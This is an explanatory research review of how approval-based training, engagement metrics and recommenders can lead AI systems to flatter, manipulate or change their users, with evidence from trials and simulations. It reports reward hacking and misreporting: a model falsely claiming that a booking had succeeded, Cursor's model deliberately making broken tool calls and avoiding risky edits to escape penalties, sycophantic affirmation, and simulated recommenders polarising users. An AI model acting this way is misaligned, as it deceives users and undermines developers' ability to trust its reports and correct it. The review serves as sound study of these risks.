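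The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read a hypothetical conflict and either an affirming or a critical AI answer. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an affirming or a more critical model over eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects in the hypothetical experiment were about two to three times as large. Yet in both experiments, participants rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again.

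A developer training on these ratings would favour the affirming model. But the experiments measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, not what they later did. They also compared affirming advice with critical advice, so some of the difference may come from critical answers that persuaded people to apologise. Some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

Anthropic has studied users' ratings of its assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Even the most common severe kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

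The team also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Users can give a low rating for harm they have noticed, but few people notice that they have been misled.

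People who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. The preference also didn't carry over fully into training. Anthropic trains a preference model, which stands in for human raters, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude, and used a standard preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer.

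The strongest evidence against a general taste for flattery comes from researchers at Meta, which trains its own assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three large collections of human comparisons between answers and checked whether agreement was appropriate in each case. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, where an assistant should agree.

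There were important exceptions, though, when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships. In those cases, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, is a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. In his December memo, Altman gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve.

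Sycophancy can also arise when training involves no users. Developers often train models on scores from an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria favouring each of 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, and then with criteria favouring the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria favoured the qualities and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The researchers had picked qualities likely to increase agreement, and randomly chosen ones raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a company that stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce a milder form of the same problem through its own scoring criteria.

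These results confirm a gap for immediate reactions to personal advice, but not for human feedback in general. Its size depends heavily on who a developer asks, what it asks them about, and how much weight it gives their answers. A developer can change all three, so the gap is more manageable than Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest.

### Liking and wanting over a month

Preferences recorded after one answer are weak evidence of how months of use affect people. In a joint MIT and OpenAI trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

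Participants who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly might have turned to ChatGPT more often, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

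The randomised comparisons were less worrying. People given the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, but they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users with the same amount of use. This comparison is also imperfect, because it adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself affected. Still, it is evidence against the idea that any feature that lengthens conversations must make people worse off.

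*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem of self-selected use by fixing the schedule and varying the model. The 2,028 British participants talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers made five versions of it, ranging from cold and formal to warm, humorous and openly interested in a relationship. They wanted to separate liking (the pleasure an experience gives) from wanting (the drive to have it again), as research on addiction does.

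Participants at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the colder versions. Wanting, however, increased. Participants with the relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference widened over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by almost 6 points. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

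The warmer versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05. If warmth does affect average emotional health over four weeks, the effect is about as small as the effects of the ranking changes Cunningham and colleagues describe.

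Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produced one additional case for every 23 people exposed to it, or about 4 percentage points. Most of these participants would therefore probably have shown the same pattern with a colder model. When combined with emotional conversations, relationship-seeking behaviour produced one additional case for every 11 people. Because the researchers set the schedule, the trial can't show whether these participants would have gone on to use the assistant more than they intended, the measure Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used to identify overuse of social media.

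For training, the timing of these changes matters most, because a developer that compares versions on first impressions will overestimate how much people will like a warm model a month later. Both attachment and appeal peaked at moderate warmth, and the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

Average scores from trials of this size can't rule out serious harm to a few people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 2,028 participants would include one or two such people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often the assistant was the cause, since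 people in crisis also seek out chatbots.

### When a longer conversation means failure

Many of the tasks people give an assistant have a natural end, unlike scrolling a feed. Someone fixing a spreadsheet formula would rather get it right in two messages than in twelve, and if it takes twelve, the assistant has probably served them badly. Longer conversations also use more of the developer's computing power. They bring in no extra revenue under a flat subscription, but they give an ad-funded assistant more chances to show ads.

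For tasks like these, people also seem able to judge how useful an assistant is separately from how much they like it. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging and likeable but not more helpful, and their helpfulness ratings didn't change as the novelty wore off. A developer could reduce the gap by asking users whether an answer helped instead of whether they liked it. That is less reliable for personal advice, where Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated the flattering answers as higher in quality.

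A short conversation isn't proof of success either. In the simulated booking scenario, the model earned good ratings by falsely reporting that the booking had succeeded. A real customer might have left quickly and satisfied, then discovered the problem at the airport. An assistant trained on approval may thus make unfinished work look finished, which a feed can rarely do. The developer can catch this by checking the result, such as whether the booking appears in the airline's records.

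Personal conversations offer no such record, and they carry the greatest risk. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, with much less in technical work. A developer could ask people months later whether the advice had been good. But among users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in ways that harmed their finances, relationships or health, most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

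## When does a system gain by changing its users?

A user who leaves a conversation with a new belief or interest brings it to the next one. An assistant's answers therefore affect the questions it later receives, much as a feed affects which videos its users later want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect. A distributional shift is a change in the inputs a learning system receives, and it is auto-induced if the system's own outputs cause it.

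A system can change who uses it, for instance when a news site's inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. It can also change what a particular person responds to, for instance when seeing a false story makes it seem more credible.

Suppose a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. The company presumably wanted only the first, but the score doesn't show which one happened.

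Some auto-induced shifts are welcome. When a collision warning makes drivers brake, fewer crashes follow, which changes the system's future data as its designers intended.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Hiding an incentive can be a sensible safeguard, but engineers who don't know it is there may accidentally reveal it when they change their training method.

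### A game against one's future self

To find out when this happens, Krueger and colleagues built a very small test based on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate. In the test, a single learner plays each round against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
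|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by ½ in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always defects earns −½ per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Despite its benign name, cooperation here represents any action that gives up reward now to change the environment for later gain, including changes that users wouldn't want. A learner that cooperates therefore fails the test.

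The learners were myopic, meaning they optimised only for the immediate reward. A myopic learner should always defect, because defecting earns ½ more in the current round whatever happened before. When the learners trained on their own, they almost always passed the test.

The results changed when the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Performance was measured by the reward in the last round of each interval, where a habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −½, so the procedure tends to copy the cooperator. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each still trained on its immediate reward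 and the rewards were unchanged.

Learners sometimes failed even when selection happened after every round. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation coincides with high rewards even though it lowers the reward in the current round. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, could make the same mistake without any outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner set to ignore the future went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time, so that setting does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

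Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperators no longer gain an advantage in selection. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with selection after every round, where cooperation still reached 20%.

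### Ten weeks of shopping suggestions

An ad-funded assistant could face a similar choice. This example uses invented numbers. The assistant can answer a user's questions plainly, which earns 1 unit a week from the ads beside its answers. Or it can add shopping suggestions. These put the user off slightly at first, so the first week earns only 0.8. But the user gradually asks more commercial questions, which attract more valuable ads, and each later week earns 2. Over ten weeks the totals are:

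plain answers: 10 × 1 = 10

shopping suggestions: 0.8 + 9 × 2 = 18.8

| Who chooses | What they compare | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A myopic learner | This week's income: 1 against 0.8 | Plain answers, every week |
| A long-horizon learner | Income over all ten weeks: 10 against 18.8 | Shopping suggestions |
| A company that keeps the winner of a ten-week trial | Income from two groups of users: 10 against 18.8 | Shopping suggestions |

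A user who gets plain answers never changes, so the myopic learner faces the same comparison every week. But the company ends up with the version that changes its users, even if myopic training produced both versions and nobody at the company intends or notices the change.

With these numbers, plain answers lead 1 to 0.8 after one week, but the suggestions lead 2.8 to 2 after two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues reported that companies typically test features for one or two weeks, so the result would depend on which length a company chose.

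The company could also use a counterpart of context swapping, reassigning its users at random between the two versions every week. Suppose that making suggestions lowers the current week's income by 0.2, and that last week's suggestions add 1.2 to this week's income whichever version the user now has. These assumptions reproduce the earlier figures of 0.8 and 2. From the second week on, half the users of each version will have had suggestions the week before, so plain answers earn 1.6 a week on average and suggestions earn 1.4. Over ten weeks, plain answers earn more, 15.4 compared with 13.4.

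Reshuffling would also hide benefits that take time to appear. A trial that reassigned viewers every week could have missed the delayed gain from YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. But if a trial runs long enough to reward a system for lasting quality, the system also has time to gain by changing its users.

The extra income doesn't show whether the user is worse off. Someone furnishing a flat might be glad of the suggestions. No advertiser has to pay for them, since the extra income comes from ads beside later conversations. But a company that chose between the versions by ad revenue would be letting advertising influence its answers, even if no advertiser was involved.

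### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which a recommender chooses the type of article that each type of user sees first. They designed the simulation so that users grow more interested in whatever topic the recommender shows them, and come back more often if they like the top article. They compared recommenders trained alone with recommenders trained in a population of 20, from which an outer loop selected the most accurate.

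Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in who used the service. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, selection increased these changes only above about 60% accuracy; below that, it reduced them. A system may therefore need to be fairly capable before it can learn to benefit from changing its users.

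Context swapping had worked in the game but did not work well in the simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and suggested a reason. Swapping slowed learning at first, which limited the change in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so their interests changed more in the end.

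This simulation shows that a company can make a change in users' interests larger by adding a selection step, without giving its recommender a new goal. The change itself was built into the simulation, so the result can't establish that real recommenders change users' interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that optimise directly for long-term engagement. They define user tampering as a system changing people's opinions to earn more reward later. Tampering is *learnable* if the system's recommendations can change a user's interests and the change would raise its reward. A system *exploits* tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make had recommendations left users' preferences unchanged. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that tampering is learnable in practically all the leading designs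 of this type.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed 30 political articles to one of five users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. So each one raised a left-wing or right-wing user's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

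A Q-learning recommender learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when the users were much more likely to click them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it followed existing preferences. It used the same strategies with users it had not encountered in training.

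However, a much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It chose the first ten articles at random and then kept to the source with the best results. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a good alternative existed. But the result also suggests that a company could forgo tampering without losing much reward, at least in this environment. The simple policy's random choices would still have polarised some users by chance.

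### Penalising change, or ignoring it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking for such effects before a company releases a new recommender. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose, so that it learns how preferences develop.
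2. Use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with changes that the designers already trust, and penalise departures from them.

Deciding which changes in users' preferences to trust is difficult. The study used two baselines: the preferences users had at the start, and the preferences they would develop if recommendations were random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, the system earned reward for choosing items that would suit users under both baselines as well as under their current preferences.

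The researchers tested this on simulated users who were more predictable, and therefore more profitable, when they held certain preferences. A long-horizon recommender drove users towards those preferences and scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a myopic one. But judged by the users' original preferences, the long-horizon recommender's items scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the myopic recommender's. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by original preferences rose to 6.21.

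Compared with the myopic system, the loss of engagement is about 8%, which is slight, as Carroll and colleagues say. But a company already using the unpenalised long-horizon system would lose 30% of its engagement by adding the penalty, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

The method also depends on how accurate the model of users is. In one check, the learned model gave the unpenalised system a score of 8.91 on the three measures combined, but its true score was 6.33. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, but a less accurate one might not. The researchers also had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and with real people they couldn't have checked the estimated preferences against the true ones.

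Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's political beliefs might be an example. They use a path-specific objective, which gives the system no credit for anything it gains through changes to a delicate part, rather than penalising the changes themselves.

The paper illustrates this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream partly melts. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short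 way, because it responds to changes that have already happened but has no incentive to cause them.

For the simulated news service, Farquhar and colleagues scored each recommender by the clicks it would have received if users' interests had stayed as they were at the start. Two other scoring methods used estimates of how interests would otherwise have developed. All three methods reduced the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

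They did not prevent the change, because showing people a topic still increased their interest in it. Even random recommendations changed interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the system's unintended effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition the researchers call stability and say is hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments also generally can't isolate how much of the reward came from changes in the user's preferences, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

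A penalty gives the system an incentive to keep users close to the baseline, even if they would have moved away from it for good reasons, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to move them or to hold them back.

### Which version of the user should judge?

Both remedies need a baseline, either the user's original preferences or those the user would otherwise have developed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any baseline is neutral. In its example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates this exposure at −100, but would rate further exposure at +100 once he believed the theories.

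If the system tries to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment, three rounds of exposure give it −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. From the third round on, it therefore does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. Other standards lead to other results:

| Whose ratings count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it will serve him for at least three rounds |
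| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he arrives as a believer, keeps him one |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | Does nothing |

The paper compares eight standards. One uses the preferences Bob would have developed without the system, and another forbids the system from altering that development. A third counts only the immediate reward, and a fourth requires somebody to decide in advance which version of Bob is right. Across the paper's examples, every standard either risks influence that the person might reasonably object to or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

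The most cautious standard, which allows influence only if every possible Bob agrees to it, rules out most influence but not all. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor would prefer either career to staying undecided, so the system may encourage Taylor toward one of them.

The paper also describes an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired user into becoming energetic. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but here the influence can look desirable. People often want a teacher or therapist to change them, so a rule that always favours the original self, as might seem obviously right for Bob, would prevent some of the most valuable help.

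This also limits what a survey can establish. The invented user might say in the first week that they dislike shopping suggestions, then honestly say after ten weeks that they like them. Asking users for a considered opinion instead of counting their clicks doesn't settle which of the two answers should count.

These examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a complete theory of how to do so. A company could likewise rule out the clearest abuses without settling every case, but it would still be making a moral choice in which it may have a financial interest.

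Making systems look less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence and gives them more time to pay off, but it also exposes harm that takes time to appear, such as the trust that a service loses through clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Changing the horizon can therefore remove one kind of undesirable influence and introduce another.

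### Which parts of an assistant have the incentive?

**Model weights** are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, usually between releases. Training that rewards each answer according to an immediate rating gives the model no incentive to change what a user will want next month. The model can still gain by influencing the rating itself, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. Rewards that depend on what users do later create an incentive to cause lasting change.

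Some research is moving in that direction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on the message a user sends after receiving an answer. The method compares the original answer with what the model would have written had it already seen that message. It uses only the user's next message, but *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) goes further and recommends that a deployed model learn continually from its own conversations.

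Cursor, which makes a programming tool, already does something close to this. It trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

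The model also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor discarded examples in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards. These behaviors don't show that the model changed what programmers wanted, but they do show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a flaw in its reward when it learns from live use.

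**Memory.** Saving notes about users, however often they are updated, doesn't by itself give an assistant an incentive to change those users, because the notes have no reward of their own. But memory does supply the information that tampering requires. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender could push left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions only because it had a record of what each had seen and clicked. If a developer trains a model to use such a record, the incentive depends on the reward. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) rewards answers that match the preferences recorded for each user in a prepared set of conversation histories. The answers can't alter those records, so this training doesn't reward changing anyone. In theory, an assistant trained this way might instead hold people to preferences they have outgrown, like the system that keeps Bob a believer, but this has not been observed.

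**The ad ranker** is the part of the system with the clearest incentive to influence people. In ChatGPT, a custom language model infers what a user is looking for from several messages and runs the ad auction, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). The system writes its own queries, which advertisers can't see, and matches ads to them, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

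When advertisers bid for outcomes such as purchases, the ranker has an incentive to make people buy. It also has an incentive to make them easier to sell to next month if it chooses each ad according to their predicted spending over that period, but not if it predicts only the response to the current ad, because later sales then don't affect its choice.

Repeated retraining strengthens this effect. At first, the monthly predictions reflect how people behaved under the old ranker. Once engineers retrain the new ranker on the results of its own use, its predictions begin to include the effects of its later choices. Carroll and colleagues proved in 2024 that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same policy that a long-horizon learner would find, even though the system never plans beyond its current choice. Real predictions are imperfect, and users and ads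 keep changing, so a real ranker may never reach that policy. The proof identifies an incentive but doesn't show that any ad ranker has followed it.

**Product experiments.** A company that compares two versions of a product and keeps the better one is running an outer loop by hand. This creates an incentive to change users whenever the trial lasts long enough for those changes to affect the result. Krueger and colleagues found the strongest effects when many versions competed and selection was frequent. Product trials usually compare only a few versions, but a company that runs hundreds of trials a year selects often.

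Whether a system gains by changing its users depends as much on what the company measures as on how long it measures. *LiveThinking* (2025), a paper on a shopping assistant for the Chinese live-streaming marketplace Taobao Live, counts orders for products that the assistant brought up in conversation. Customers place most of these orders within 15 minutes, so a lasting change in the customer has little time to raise the score. It has much more time if the company measures daily return rates over several weeks. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew did well on daily returns, but the published accounts don't establish whether the model had changed what users wanted or had given them more of what they already liked.

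## How much have recommenders and assistants been shown to change people?

An incentive to change users matters only if the system can change them. Researchers have strong evidence that feeds change what people see and do on a platform, and much weaker evidence that they change what people lastingly believe or want. For example, if a video app starts showing someone baking clips and they stay longer each evening, both their feed and their behaviour on the platform have changed. The app has shaped their preferences only if they have come to want to bake and would still want to after deleting it.

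### What feeds show to artificial accounts

Researchers often study what a feed shows by running artificial accounts with fixed interests. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 of them for 10 to 16 days in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). Each account first searched for its topic and watched at least 25 matching videos, then browsed the "For You" feed for up to an hour a day. The researchers used a language model to check whether each video suited the account. The account watched suitable videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and it soon skipped the others.

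For accounts that started with an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic, the share of videos matching their interests quickly reached about 70%, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Other accounts started with only a polarising topic, though they also watched any cooking videos that appeared. The eight interested in climate change saw six videos about it in total, while the eight interested in US politics saw 5,117 political videos. The political accounts mostly got videos from the side they had started on, with no drift towards either side. Four further accounts that liked both sides equally got mostly left-leaning videos, and the imbalance grew slightly.

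On X, the slant was the other way. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts in the weeks after the 2024 US presidential election. The accounts were in 14 groups, and a language model played a different kind of American in each. X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did. The direction of any slant may therefore depend on the platform and on current events.

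Neither audit can show that a feed changes people, because the researchers fixed each account's interests in advance. Such audits also can't easily show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed the latter problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 Americans, deliberately over-representing heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations by a simple rule, such as always playing the top suggestion.

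On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When other bots switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

These results suggest that in 2021 and 2022 the viewers reached extreme videos more through their own choices than through YouTube's recommendations. But the method takes each person's existing tastes as given, so it can't rule out that recommendations helped form those tastes years earlier, perhaps before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

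### Turning the algorithm off

A three-month experiment with real users tested whether feed algorithms change attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to give people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. This reduced the time people spent on the platforms and, according to Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, changed what they saw. Political content on Facebook rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The researchers detected no change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

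A companion experiment tested whether feeds trap people in echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which also left polarisation unchanged but reduced people's knowledge of the news.

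Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists several reasons for caution. People with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also use recommenders. Their friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends posted. The academic who monitored the collaboration said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, although he judged the studies rigorous.

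### Turning it on

People who have used a ranked feed for years may already have changed by the time researchers switch it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this by switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

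Switching the algorithm on raised users' engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of these users called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on the same opinions. That comparison included three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect.

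One possible reason is that users newly exposed to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The researchers estimated that these users' chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off didn't noticeably change which kinds of accounts people followed.

People who were already using the chronological feed had chosen it, so they may differ from other users. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the results, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new opinions would have lasted if these users had returned to the chronological feed.

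### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Change to the feed | What people saw or did | What they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | Less time; more political and untrustworthy content | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content, Facebook | More content from the other side; less incivility | No detectable change |
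| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, X | Little change in accounts followed | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, X | More engagement; more conservative accounts followed | More conservative on issues; no change in partisanship |

The direction of the switch explains the disagreement better than duration does. On X, only switching the algorithm on changed opinions. Duration alone can't explain why seven weeks on X had an effect and three months on Facebook did not. The choice of outcome also matters, since Gauthier and colleagues, like the Meta researchers, found no effect on dislike of the other party. The opinions that changed were about current issues. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests these may shift faster than political identity.

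Platforms also differ. In 2023, X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans, whereas an algorithm that showed each group more posts from its own side might produce no average political shift.

Researchers can change even people's dislike of the other party by reordering their feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments on X that moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feed and changed how participants felt about their opponents. Participants also became angrier or less angry by about five points while scrolling, but this effect was gone after the experiment. The number of times they opened X each day did not measurably change. The Meta experiments found the opposite pattern, a change in behaviour but not in attitudes. Engagement data are therefore a poor guide to whether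 a system is changing what its users think.

All these experiments could also miss effects on society. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may change what people post, which affects everyone, including users with chronological feeds. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that chronological feeds would make online debate less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already engage with. That could happen without any individual becoming less partisan.

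### What a persuasive conversation can do

An assistant can answer a person's particular objections, which a post in a feed can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again. Agreement moved by 9.4 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

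They then tested what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times more computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

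The method for choosing replies works much like a recommender. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, an assistant wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is more surprising. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, but the two are probably about the same size, so the difference likely comes from training after the initial stage. A company may therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive in a routine update, perhaps without meaning to. The share of claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer version.

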